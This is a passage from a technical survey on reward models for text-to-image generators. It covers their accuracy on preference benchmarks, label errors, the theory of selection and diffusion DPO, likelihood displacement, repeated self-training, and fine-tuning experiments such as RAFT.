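All the models above learned from finished pictures. DiT-Reward, DRM and the noise-aware reward model of latent preference optimisation (LPO) instead take their features from inside a diffusion model. Diffusion models already work on noisy images, so a score head on their internal layers can in principle rate a partly denoised image. A developer could then build preference pairs for single denoising steps and stop generating a poor candidate early. However, the score head depends on one generator's internal representation, so a generator with a different representation needs a new head.

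### Accuracy on held-out choices

The usual test measures how often a reward model scores the image people chose above the other image in the pair. The table lists accuracy in per cent, with the year of each test in brackets.

| Reward model or judge | Year | ImageReward (2023) | Pick-a-Pic (2023) | HPD v2 (2023) | HPD v3 (2025) | GenAI-Bench (2024) | Multimodal RewardBench 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
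| LAION aesthetic predictor | 2022 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 | – | – |
| ImageReward | 2023 | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 | – | 54.0 |
| PickScore | 2023 | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 | 70.0 | 58.6 |
| HPSv2 | 2023 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 54.7 |
| HPSv3 | 2025 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 | 70.9 | 60.2 |
| RationalRewards | 2026 | – | – | – | – | 69.8 | 64.2 |
| RubricRM, 9B | 2026 | – | – | – | – | 74.1 | 72.0 |
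| Thinking Reward Model | 2026 | – | – | – | – | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.4, general model | 2026 | – | – | – | – | 64.2 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, general model | 2025 | – | – | – | – | 73.1 | 74.4 |

The figures for the first four tests come from *HPSv3*. The HPSv3 model was trained on parts of all four collections, which gives it an advantage on those tests. On GenAI-Bench, Kan and colleagues tested the three older reward models, their own model and GPT-5.4, and Wang and colleagues list a score for Gemini 3 Pro.

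*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is the hardest of these tests. The team collected images from strong generators of that year, including GPT-image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Nine vision-language models judged every pair in both orders, and the team discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the 18 verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then judged the rest, and the team removed pairs on which they disagreed widely or had no clear preference. The remaining 1,000 text-to-image pairs are hard for automatic judges but fairly clear to people, with 95.3% agreement between annotators. A new annotator would probably agree somewhat less often, because the team selected pairs on which these three agreed.

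Gemini 3 Pro has the best score on this test, 74.4%, and Kan and colleagues list the same score for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. RubricRM leads the models trained specifically on preferences, with 72.0%. Small differences mean little, because with 1,000 pairs, sampling error alone is nearly 3 points either way. Scores for the same model also vary between papers. Bai and colleagues report 64.5% for the general model Qwen3.5-9B, while Kan and colleagues report 66.3%. The Thinking Reward Model's score excludes pairs it scored as ties. Both that model and RubricRM were trained partly on EvalMuse, one of the five collections that supplied the test's prompts, although Hu and colleagues used only the collections' test portions.

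The structured explanations seem to help. The eight-billion-parameter backbone of RationalRewards scored 59.4% before training and 64.2% afterwards. The model that supplied the justifications, which is four times larger, scored 64.1%. When Wang and colleagues trained the same backbone on judgements the larger model made without the human choices, it scored only 57.4%. For the Thinking Reward Model, the worked examples raised accuracy from 59.4% to 65.8%, and the preference pairs added another 2.1 points.

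Some published tests measure how well a reward model ranks whole generators, which is much easier than ranking individual images. ImageReward put six generators in the same order as people did, although it was right on only 65% of individual pairs. Averaging over a thousand images per generator hides most of the individual mistakes. Images for a dataset are chosen individually, so pairwise accuracy is more relevant.

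### How many labels would be wrong

If a developer labels 760,000 randomly drawn pairs with a reward model that is right 75% of the time, about 190,000 labels will disagree with the human choice. With an accuracy of 60.2%, which HPSv3 scores on Multimodal RewardBench 2, about 302,000 would disagree.

Some of these disagreements arise because the person chose differently from the majority, not because the reward model made an error. If a test has one human choice per pair, a person picks the majority's favourite 85% of the time, and the reward model's errors are independent of the person's, then a reward model that agrees with the majority with probability $q$ will score $0.85q+0.15(1-q)$. A score of 75% then implies $q\approx0.86$, so about 109,000 of the 760,000 labels would go against the majority. This correction hardly applies to Multimodal RewardBench 2, where the annotators nearly always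 agreed.

Developers rarely pair images at random, though, and a label's accuracy depends on the margin. If the Bradley–Terry probabilities are right, labels on the six possible pairs of the four kettle images will be correct 77% of the time on average, compared with the 91% calculated earlier for A against D. With 760,000 pairs like A and D, about 69,000 labels would be wrong.

Hu and colleagues' results show the same pattern, with the source of the images as a proxy for the margin, since two images from different generators tend to differ more in quality than two from the same one.

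| Judge | Same generator | Different generators |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1% | 71.0% |

A developer who samples all candidates from one generator should therefore expect accuracy closer to the middle column than to the headline figure. Choosing candidates with extreme scores recovers some of the lost accuracy. Xu and colleagues had ImageReward pick the best images from pools of 9, 25 or 64, and people preferred its picks to random ones 77.1% of the time, well above its 65% accuracy on ordinary test pairs.

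A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on the test's labels. Kan and colleagues found mismatched images and wrong labels in GenAI-Bench, so three experts judged its pairs again. HPSv3's accuracy was 70.9% on the full set and 81.0% on the pairs where all three experts agreed with the original label. The removed pairs were a mixture of faulty labels and close calls, so the 10-point difference does not show how common either was.

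### Two good images from a newer generator

PickScore agrees with the human choice on 79.8% of the pairs in HPD v2, 65.6% in HPD v3 and 58.6% in Multimodal RewardBench 2. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models do worse on recent images because they learned from much older ones. Many early comparisons were decided by obvious flaws, and a model that learned to detect those has little basis for choosing when neither image has them.

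The dataset experiment in *HPSv3* supports this explanation. The same architecture trained on HPD v2 alone reached 82.3% on the HPD v2 test but 66.6% on HPD v3. Trained on the full mixture, which included photographs and images from newer generators, it reached 76.9% on HPD v3. So the architecture could handle the newer comparisons after training on similar ones.

GenAI-Bench and Multimodal RewardBench 2 also rank the models differently. PickScore beats GPT-5.4 by about 6 points on GenAI-Bench, which dates from 2024, but loses by about 9 on the newer test. General models aren't misled by training on old preference data, and they handle complicated prompts better. Besides newer images, Multimodal RewardBench 2 has harder prompts, and its filter removed the pairs that were easy for nearly every judge. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) shows how much the prompts matter. On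 prompts from WISE, a collection that tests knowledge of the world, judges matched human choices only 47% to 66% of the time. Separating out the effect of newer images would require giving the same annotators the same prompts with pictures from old and new generators.

*HPSv3++* (2026), the follow-up to *HPSv3*, keeps the reward model up to date by adding preference data from stronger generators and restricting the weight updates so that the model retains what it learned from the earlier data. It then conditions the score on how capable the generator is and how far its reinforcement learning has progressed. This should help the model score images that have changed during the generator's training, but a builder has to supply the right description of the generator with each image.

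### Accurate models that choose poor training data

Models with higher accuracy generally select better outputs. Hu and colleagues had seven vision-language models choose the best of eight outputs in a knockout tournament, on four kinds of task. The correlation between a model's accuracy on their test and the quality of its selections was above 0.8 for every task. When GPT-5 chose the outputs, the generator FLUX's score on a test of prompt-following rose from 73% to 79%.

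But accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even though they affect a generator trained on the resulting dataset differently. Random mistakes partly cancel out, while a consistent bias pushes the generator the same way on every prompt. For example, the LAION aesthetic predictor, in the first row of the accuracy table, scores images without using the prompt, yet it is right on 76.8% of pairs in HPD v2, more often than ImageReward. A builder who relied on that figure would fill a dataset with attractive images that might have nothing to do with their prompts. *HPSv3* also reports that the predictor strongly favours oil paintings.

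Selecting the images with the highest scores can magnify a bias that looks harmless in a test of random pairs, because those images include the ones the reward model overrates most. The *HPSv3* team generated a batch of images, kept the one with the highest score, added some noise to it and generated the next batch from it, repeating this for several rounds. When they used PickScore to score the images, the published examples became oversaturated and drifted from their prompts.

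Pairwise accuracy can also miss inconsistency in how a model scores individual images. RationalRewards and Qwen3-VL-32B are equally accurate on Multimodal RewardBench 2, but Wang and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-32B, a general model, may give very different scores to two images of similar quality when it rates each one alone. In their online reinforcement learning experiments, it improved FLUX.1-dev by 5.6 points on an automatic test, while RationalRewards improved it by 9.4. The same inconsistency would affect a dataset built from single-image scores, because some of the largest score differences would come from noise.

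## Theory: what selection and pairing teach a generator

When a developer fine-tunes a generator on selected images, the acceptance rate determines how much the generator can learn from the selection. Suppose the developer keeps every image whose score passes a fixed threshold. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the generator produces image $x$ for a given prompt, and let $\alpha$ be the share of its images that pass. Among the accepted images, $x$ has probability $p(x)/\alpha$, so each accepted image is $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before and their relative probabilities stay the same.

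The usual measure of how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, averaged over outputs from the new distribution. Here the ratio is $1/\alpha$ for every accepted image, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{accepted}}\,\|\,p)=-\ln\alpha .$$

With natural logarithms, the distance is measured in nats. One nat, about 1.44 bits, corresponds to outputs becoming $e\approx2.72$ times as likely. If one image in four passes, the distance is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 nats. A generator that learned the accepted distribution perfectly would move exactly that far. Keeping the worst quarter of the images would give the same distance, so it measures the size of the change, not whether it is an improvement.

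Keeping the best of four images, as in the kettle example, selects less strictly than a threshold that a quarter of images pass, because about a third of groups of four contain no image from the generator's top quarter and the developer still keeps one image from each of those groups. If no scores are tied, the distance for best-of-four is $\ln4-\tfrac34$, or 0.64 nats.

### Which prompts contribute

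With a fixed threshold, a prompt adds nothing to the dataset if none of its images passes. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, therefore multiply the distance by the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts passes:

$$I_K(\alpha)=\big(1-(1-\alpha)^K\big)\,(-\ln\alpha).$$

| Acceptance rate | Distance, in nats | Chance of an accepted image in 4 attempts | Expected nats, K = 4 | Expected nats, K = 16 |
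|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | over 99.9% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 94% | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 68% | 0.95 | 1.37 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 4% | 0.18 | 0.68 |

An easy prompt almost always yields an accepted image, but that image is close to what the generator would have produced anyway. A very hard prompt can yield an accepted image far from the usual output, but rarely does so in four attempts. The expected contribution therefore peaks between these extremes, at an acceptance rate of about 22% with four attempts and just under 10% with sixteen.

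Xu, Zeng and Zhao generated four images for each of 2,000 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, then used an automatic check of objects, counts, colours and positions to accept or reject each image. About 20% of the prompts had no accepted image, and nearly half of those were about position. Among the other prompts, 48% had all four images accepted. Prompts with one or two accepted images made up 27% of the data but accounted for 77% of what a user would gain from seeing the best of four. This concentration may explain why, in the paper's fine-tuning experiment, the generator learned no more from selected images than from random ones.

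The formula describes one way of collecting data, and there may be better ones. A developer can make more attempts at hard prompts, rewrite them so the generator succeeds more often, or sample again as the generator improves. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a generator that learns to place a kettle correctly may get better at placing other objects. The formula also ignores rejected images. At an acceptance rate of 95%, about 19% of prompts have at least one rejected image among four attempts, and those images show errors the generator still makes occasionally.

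### From a penalised reward to DPO

DPO does learn from rejected images. Its derivation, which Wallace and colleagues adapt from language models, starts from a different goal from imitation. The aim is to find the generator $p$ with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_p\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

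The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. To check this, rewrite the objective as $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)+\beta\ln Z$. The second term doesn't depend on $p$, and the first is largest, at zero, when $p=p^*$.

Suppose the reference model could produce only the four kettle images, each with a probability of 25%. The best generator would then produce them in these proportions:

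| Image | Score | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 56% | 79% | 98% |
| B | 0.4 | 25% | 16% | 2% |
| C | −0.3 | 13% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| D | −1.1 | 6% | 1% | under 0.1% |

The next step is to solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x)=\beta\ln\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}+\beta\ln Z .$$

$Z$ is impossible to calculate in practice because it sums over every possible image. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z$ cancels. Replacing $p^*$ with the generator in training, $p_\theta$, leaves

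$$m=\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(x_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(x_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l)},\qquad L_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma(m).$$

This is the pairwise loss used to train reward models, with the generator's changes in likelihood in place of the scores. The DPO margin $m$ is positive when training has made the ratio of the winner's likelihood to the loser's higher than it is under the reference model.

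The derivation relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when it fails. The paper uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one choice divided by the probability of the other. If scores explain people's choices, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to those of A over C. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. Then 84% should prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no set of scores fits, even though the majority ranking is still A, B, C. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network can't remove the error caused by this mismatch.

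Labelling the pairs with a reward model does not solve this problem. A single score per image always produces consistent labels, so the pairs appear to fit the assumption. The mismatch with people's choices arises earlier, when the reward model is trained.

### The loss for diffusion models

The DPO loss needs the probability of a finished image, which is impractical to compute for a diffusion model because a huge number of denoising sequences can end in the same image. Wallace and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to the whole sequence. They then use a standard inequality to replace the comparison of whole sequences with an average over single denoising steps, which gives an upper bound on the original loss. They make the partly noisy images for these steps by adding noise to the finished ones, because working out which sequences the generator would have followed is intractable.

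The result uses only errors in estimating noise. For the winner, let

$$e_\theta^w=\|\epsilon^w-\epsilon_\theta(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2$$

be the squared error of the generator in training, and $e_{\text{ref}}^w$ the error of the reference model on the same noisy image. Define $e_\theta^l$ and $e_{\text{ref}}^l$ in the same way for the loser. The loss is

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\,\ln\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\big[(e_\theta^w-e_{\text{ref}}^w)-(e_\theta^l-e_{\text{ref}}^l)\big]\Big).$$

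- The first bracket, $e_\theta^w-e_{\text{ref}}^w$, is negative if training has made the generator better than the reference model at denoising the winner.
- The second bracket, $e_\theta^l-e_{\text{ref}}^l$, is the same comparison for the loser. Its minus sign means that a larger error on the loser lowers the loss.
- $T$ is the number of denoising steps and $\omega_t$ a weight for each noise level, which is usually constant.
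- $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. It also determines how quickly the loss flattens out as the difference between the brackets grows.
- The average runs over pairs, noise levels and random draws of noise.

Wallace and colleagues combined $T$ and $\beta$ into one constant and found that values from 2,000 to 5,000 worked well. At the start of training, the generator and the reference model are identical, so both brackets are zero and the loss is $\ln2$, or 0.69. Suppose the constant is 2,000 and training lowers the winner's error by 0.0004 and raises the loser's by 0.0002. The difference between the brackets is then −0.0006, which makes the margin 1.2 and the loss 0.26.

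The derivation assumes that the reference model generated the images in the pairs, but Wallace and colleagues, like many developers, used images from other generators in their experiments. Because of this mismatch and the approximations above, exact results about DPO are only a guide to what happens in a diffusion model.

### Random and systematic label errors

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies labels that flip at random, each with the same probability $\varepsilon$. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to D, and 30% of the labels flip. The share of labels that favour A is then $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$. The log-odds, which are also the ideal DPO margin, fall from 2.20 to 0.66.

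The flips weaken the preference, but A still wins. As long as fewer than half of the labels flip, the majority stays on the right side, and more data will reveal it. If the developer knows the flip rate, a corrected loss can also restore the full strength:

$$L_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l)-\varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Here $L(w,l)$ is the DPO loss for the recorded label, and $L(l,w)$ is the loss for the reversed label. At a flip rate of 30%, the first loss gets a weight of 1.75 and the second a weight of −0.75. Averaged over the flips, the weighted sum equals the loss on clean labels.

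The correction requires more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error that is proportional to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. With 30% flips, the bound is 2.5 times as large as with clean labels, so the same guarantee takes about six times as many pairs. Their proof covers a simplified class of generators, and their experiments used text.

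A reward model's mistakes usually have a pattern. Suppose the reward model from the earlier example, which cannot tell left from right, always scores the brighter image higher, and that in 30% of the kettle pairs the brighter image has the kettle on the wrong side. The overall error rate is again 30%, but all the errors fall on those pairs, where every label is wrong. Scoring the images again produces the same labels, and adding more pairs trains the generator more reliably toward bright images. The correction for random flips doesn't help either, because it assumes one flip rate for all pairs.

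*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL with human choices in Pick-a-Pic. The model's labels tended to favour a coherent scene and a consistent style, while people gave more weight to photographic realism. Simply mixing the two kinds of label therefore pulls the generator towards the model's preferences.

They propose having people label a random subset of the pairs and using it to correct the rest. Code a label as 1 if the second image wins and 0 if the first does. Pairs without a human label keep the machine's label $\hat z$. A pair with a human label $z$ gets the training target

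$$\hat z+\frac{n}{n_h}\,(z-\hat z),$$

where $n$ is the total number of pairs and $n_h$ the number that people labelled. If people label a quarter of the pairs, the ratio is 4. Where the person and the machine agree, the target stays at 0 or 1. Where the machine chose 0 and the person chose 1, the target is 4, so each disagreement also stands in for similar mistakes on pairs that nobody checked.

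Pham and colleagues prove that the resulting loss equals, on average, the loss on human labels for all the pairs, however poor the machine labels are. With few human labels, though, the loss in a single run can be far from that average. The machine labeller must also be independent of the human labels used for the correction. A reward model trained on those labels will tend to agree with them, so the correction will shrink towards zero while errors on the other pairs remain.

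### Margins without a limit

Even correct labels can cause problems if they are unanimous. Wills and colleagues show that a unanimous preference has no finite ideal margin in DPO either, because DPO uses the same loss as reward-model training.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) explains why this undermines the penalty in DPO. If one output always wins, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward, and the best generator gives the loser a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$, because any finite penalty is negligible next to an infinite reward. Small samples of human choices can have the same effect. If 80% of people prefer an image, five people will all choose it about a third of the time.

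A reward model picks the same winner every time it scores a given pair. In the kettle example, the scores of A and B imply that 69% of people would prefer A, but the preference pair records only that A won. Because no label ever favors B, the ideal DPO margin has no limit, although the reward model's finite scores could have provided one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in reinforcement learning, a reward model that does not fit its training labels too closely keeps the rewards finite, and that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. Storing only the winner and loser of each pair also removes the protection, even though a reward model made the labels.

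A developer who keeps the scores can restore the limit by training on the predicted probability instead of the bare label:

$$L=-0.69\,\ln\sigma(m)-0.31\,\ln\sigma(-m).$$

This loss is lowest when the margin, the difference between the two scores, is 0.8. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose another solution, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses a squared error to pull the likelihood ratio towards a finite target. They tested it only on small artificial problems.

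In practice, limited training and conflicting pairs keep the margin finite, as they do for reward models. But DPO can widen it in undesirable ways.

### How both images can become less likely

In the numerical example for the diffusion loss, the winner's error fell by 0.0004 and the loser's rose by 0.0002. Suppose instead that the winner's error rises by 0.0010 and the loser's by 0.0016. The difference is still −0.0006, so the loss is still 0.26. But the generator has become worse at denoising both images, which suggests that it has become less likely to produce either. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

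Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, observed it while training Stable Diffusion 1.5. The errors on winners and losers both tended to rise even as the gap between them widened, and image quality could deteriorate. Their explanation looks at a single training step. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the winner's and loser's errors, meaning the directions in which a change to the weights increases each error fastest. Apart from a common factor, a DPO step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta(g_w-g_l)$. The winner's error then changes by approximately

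$$\Delta e^w\approx-\eta\left(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\right).$$

If the two gradients are orthogonal, the last term is zero and the winner improves as much as it would without the loser. If they point in similar directions, damaging the loser also damages the winner. If the gradients are equally long and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, the winner improves by only a tenth as much. At the same angle, if the loser's gradient is 1.5 times as long as the winner's, the winner gets worse.

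Fu and colleagues therefore reduce the loser's gradient whenever this formula predicts harm to the winner. Calculating the full gradients would take too much computation, so they estimate the reduction from the network's output and add a safety margin.

Two pictures that differ only in the position of the kettle would probably have similar gradients. Such a pair makes it clear which difference mattered, unlike a pair such as A and D, but it also has a higher risk of displacement. For language models, *DPO-Shift* (2025) likewise attributes displacement to winners and losers with similar meanings. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews proposed causes, which also include the state of the model before DPO and its limited capacity, but notes evidence that similar pairs contribute more to displacement than other pairs do.

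Probabilities must add up to 1, so if both outputs become less likely, others become more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that these others can be unlike anything in the training data. DPO's penalty does not reliably prevent this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that a penalty must meet a certain condition to prevent displacement, but does not prove that meeting it is enough.

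In *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a toy experiment. They trained a small diffusion model to produce points on a circle in a 32-dimensional space, then used DPO to make it prefer the right half. The points moved to the right, but many left the circle. Realistic images similarly occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. The diffusion loss counts an error equally in every direction, including directions that lead away from realistic images. The experiment shows that DPO can cause this damage, but not how common it is in large generators.

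### Repeating the selection

Developers can also repeat SFT, using each new version of the generator to make the next dataset. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves what this process leads to under idealised conditions. In each round, the generator produces $K$ outputs, and someone picks one, choosing output $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. For two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next generator learns the distribution of the chosen outputs.

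The theorem assumes that every generator learns this distribution perfectly and that the reward stays the same throughout. It also assumes that the reward has a highest value $r_*$ that the first generator can already reach. Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of $e^{r(x)}$ then rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(e^{r(x)}\big)}{e^{r_*}} .$$

The gain is larger when the outputs differ more in reward. If the generator produced only the four kettle images, equally often, one round with $K=4$ would raise the average reward from 1.47 to at least 1.77. Improvement stops only when all outputs have the same reward.

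If the first generator has some chance of producing an output with the highest reward, repeated selection eventually yields a generator that produces only such outputs. These outputs keep their original proportions relative to one another, so some variety can survive. But if the reward model gives nearly every image a slightly different score, very few images share the top score, and almost all the variety disappears. The theorem does not guarantee that people would like the result, because repeated selection also amplifies the reward model's biases.

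As $K$ grows, each round approaches multiplying every output's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescaling. After $t$ such rounds, the result matches the solution to the penalised reward problem with $\beta=1/t$. The table for the four kettle images therefore also shows the effect of repeated selection with a very large $K$. Image A makes up 56% of outputs after one round, 79% after two and 98% after five. Each round starts from the previous round's generator, so the pull towards the original generator keeps weakening. A single round can't make any output more than $K$ times as likely, which limits the loss of variety if the developer stops there.

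Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theorem with CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator was producing almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward did not favour any class by design, but the class shares still diverged because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

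Mixing in reference data, either real images or samples from the original generator, limits the drift. Suppose the training mixture contains $\lambda$ parts of selected outputs for each part of reference data. The average of $e^{r(x)}$ still ends up higher than in the reference data, but every output keeps at least $1/(1+\lambda)$ of its reference probability, however many rounds follow. With equal parts, that is half. For small amounts of selected data, where $\lambda<1/(K-1)$, Ferbach and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the distance from the reference distribution:

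$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\le-\ln\big(1-\lambda(K-1)\big).$$

With four candidates and one selected image for every five reference images, the limit is 0.92 nats. This second guarantee holds only if selected outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the mixture, so it does not cover a dataset that consists mostly of selected images. In an experiment that mixed in two real CIFAR-10 images for every selected one, the class shares stayed roughly equal, and the reward rose before levelling off.

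Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers selection by someone deliberately trying to mislead the generator, and finds that a limited amount of real data is not enough protection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) considers people whose tastes change in response to what the generator produces. A generator can then keep satisfying its users while its output and their preferences both drift from where they started.

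## Experiments on fine-tuning with images a reward model selects

The theorem on repeated selection assumes that each new generator learns the selected images' distribution perfectly. In practice, a generator trains on a limited number of images, and training on its own output can change it regardless of how the reward model scored those images. To find out what the reward model contributed, researchers have to train a second copy of the generator on randomly chosen images.

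### Four ways to use the scores

The common recipes all start by sampling several images for each prompt and scoring them. Most then differ only in the weight $w$ that each image gets in the ordinary denoising loss:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\;w(x_0,c)\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2 .$$

- **Top image:** the highest-scoring image for each prompt gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0.
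- **Threshold:** every image above a fixed score gets a weight of 1, so a prompt can contribute several images or none.
- **Reward weighting:** every image stays in the set, with a weight that rises with its score, such as $e^{r/\beta}$.
- **Good and bad labels:** every image counts equally, but a marker in the prompt tells the generator which images are bad. At generation time, the developer asks for the good kind or steers away from the bad.

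For the four kettle images, the recipes divide the training weight as follows:

| Recipe | A (1.2) | B (0.4) | C (−0.3) | D (−1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top image | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threshold at 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Weight $e^{r}$ | 56% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| Labels | 25%, good | 25%, good | 25%, bad | 25%, bad |

The percentages for $e^{r}$ are the same as those for the penalised reward problem with $\beta=1$. A generator that fitted the weighted images perfectly would therefore reach the same solution that DPO is designed to reach. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) describes another way to reach it, which is to keep each image with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. With $\beta=1$, this method always keeps image A, and keeps B, C and D 45%, 22% and 10% of the time. With $\beta=0.2$,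 it keeps even B less than 2% of the time, so it discards nearly everything except the top image. Developers therefore usually keep a fixed share, such as the best of N. The paper proves that this also solves a penalised reward problem, but with a reshaped reward.

### The first experiments

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, applied reward weighting to Stable Diffusion 1.5. They composed about 2,700 simple prompts that asked for a certain number, colour or background, and people marked about 27,500 generated images as good or bad matches. A reward model learned to predict the marks, and its score $r$ became the weight:

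$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[-r(x,c)\ln p_\theta(x\,|\,c)\big]+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[-\ln p_\theta(x\,|\,c)\big].$$

The second term, with strength $\kappa$, is ordinary training on 625,000 real images, which limits overfitting. Nine people then compared the fine-tuned and original generators on each of 120 prompts. In 50% of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine preferred the fine-tuned generator for its match to the prompt. Image quality fell slightly with the full method and much more with training on the human-labelled images alone. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the original generator scored 13.97, the version trained with the full method 16.76, and the version trained only on labelled images 26.59.

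Lee and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best 4 of 16 images from the original generator, without fine-tuning it. Compared directly with these picks, the fine-tuned generator's images won a seven-vote majority more often for matching the prompt (20% against 10%) but less often for image quality (3% against 20%). The ablations varied the data mixture but not the weights, so they don't show how much the scores contributed.

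Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, turned top-image selection into a loop:

1. Sample $K$ outputs for each prompt in a batch.
2. Score them and keep the highest-scoring output for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the generator on the kept outputs, then start again with the new version.

Because the method ranks outputs within a prompt, the scale of the scores doesn't matter. In one experiment, the team restored Stable Diffusion 1.5's ability to produce 256×256 images, which it had lost in later training. They used ten one-word prompts, such as "airplane" and "frog", and an aesthetic predictor as the reward model. The average aesthetic score rose from 4.63 to 6.14 in 8.4 minutes of training, compared with 415 minutes for an early online reinforcement learning method. But the team used the same predictor to select the training data and measure the improvement, and they didn't train a version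 on random images for comparison.

The labelling recipe comes from *Human Preference Score*, which fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a mixture of generated and real images, with "Weird image." added before the prompts of low-scoring images. At each step of generation, the fine-tuned model estimates the noise once for the user's prompt and once for "Weird image.", and the sampler moves the result towards the first estimate and away from the second.

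Xu and colleagues compared these three recipes with their own method, which back-propagates through the reward model. All the versions started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, used ImageReward as the scorer, and were trained with the same settings. People then ranked the images. The table shows how often they preferred each version's images to the original model's.

| Method | 466 real users' prompts | 90 designed prompts |
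|---|---|---|
| "Weird image." label | 55% | 52% |
| Reward weighting | 40% | 43% |
| RAFT, one round | 50% | 42% |
| RAFT, two rounds | 31% | 33% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21% | 26% |
| Back-propagation through the reward model | 59% | 58% |

Two of the three selection recipes failed to improve the generator. Xu and colleagues attribute RAFT's decline over successive rounds to overfitting. They attribute the poor result of reward weighting to its use of weights between 0 and 1, which reduce the influence of bad images without removing it. The other two recipes, unlike RAFT, mixed in real images, which theory predicts will limit drift. The researchers had a stake in their own method and may have tuned the others less carefully. Even so, the comparison shows that fine-tuning on high-scoring images can make a generator worse, as judged by people.

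Two other studies from 2023 reported improvements. The RichHF-18K study sampled eight images per prompt from Google's generator Muse and kept the best one if its predicted score passed a threshold. People preferred the fine-tuned Muse to the original more often than the reverse. DreamSync kept images that passed checks by two vision-language models, one for matching the prompt and one for aesthetics. Fine-tuning on these images raised scores on two tests of prompt-following by 1.7% and 2.9%.

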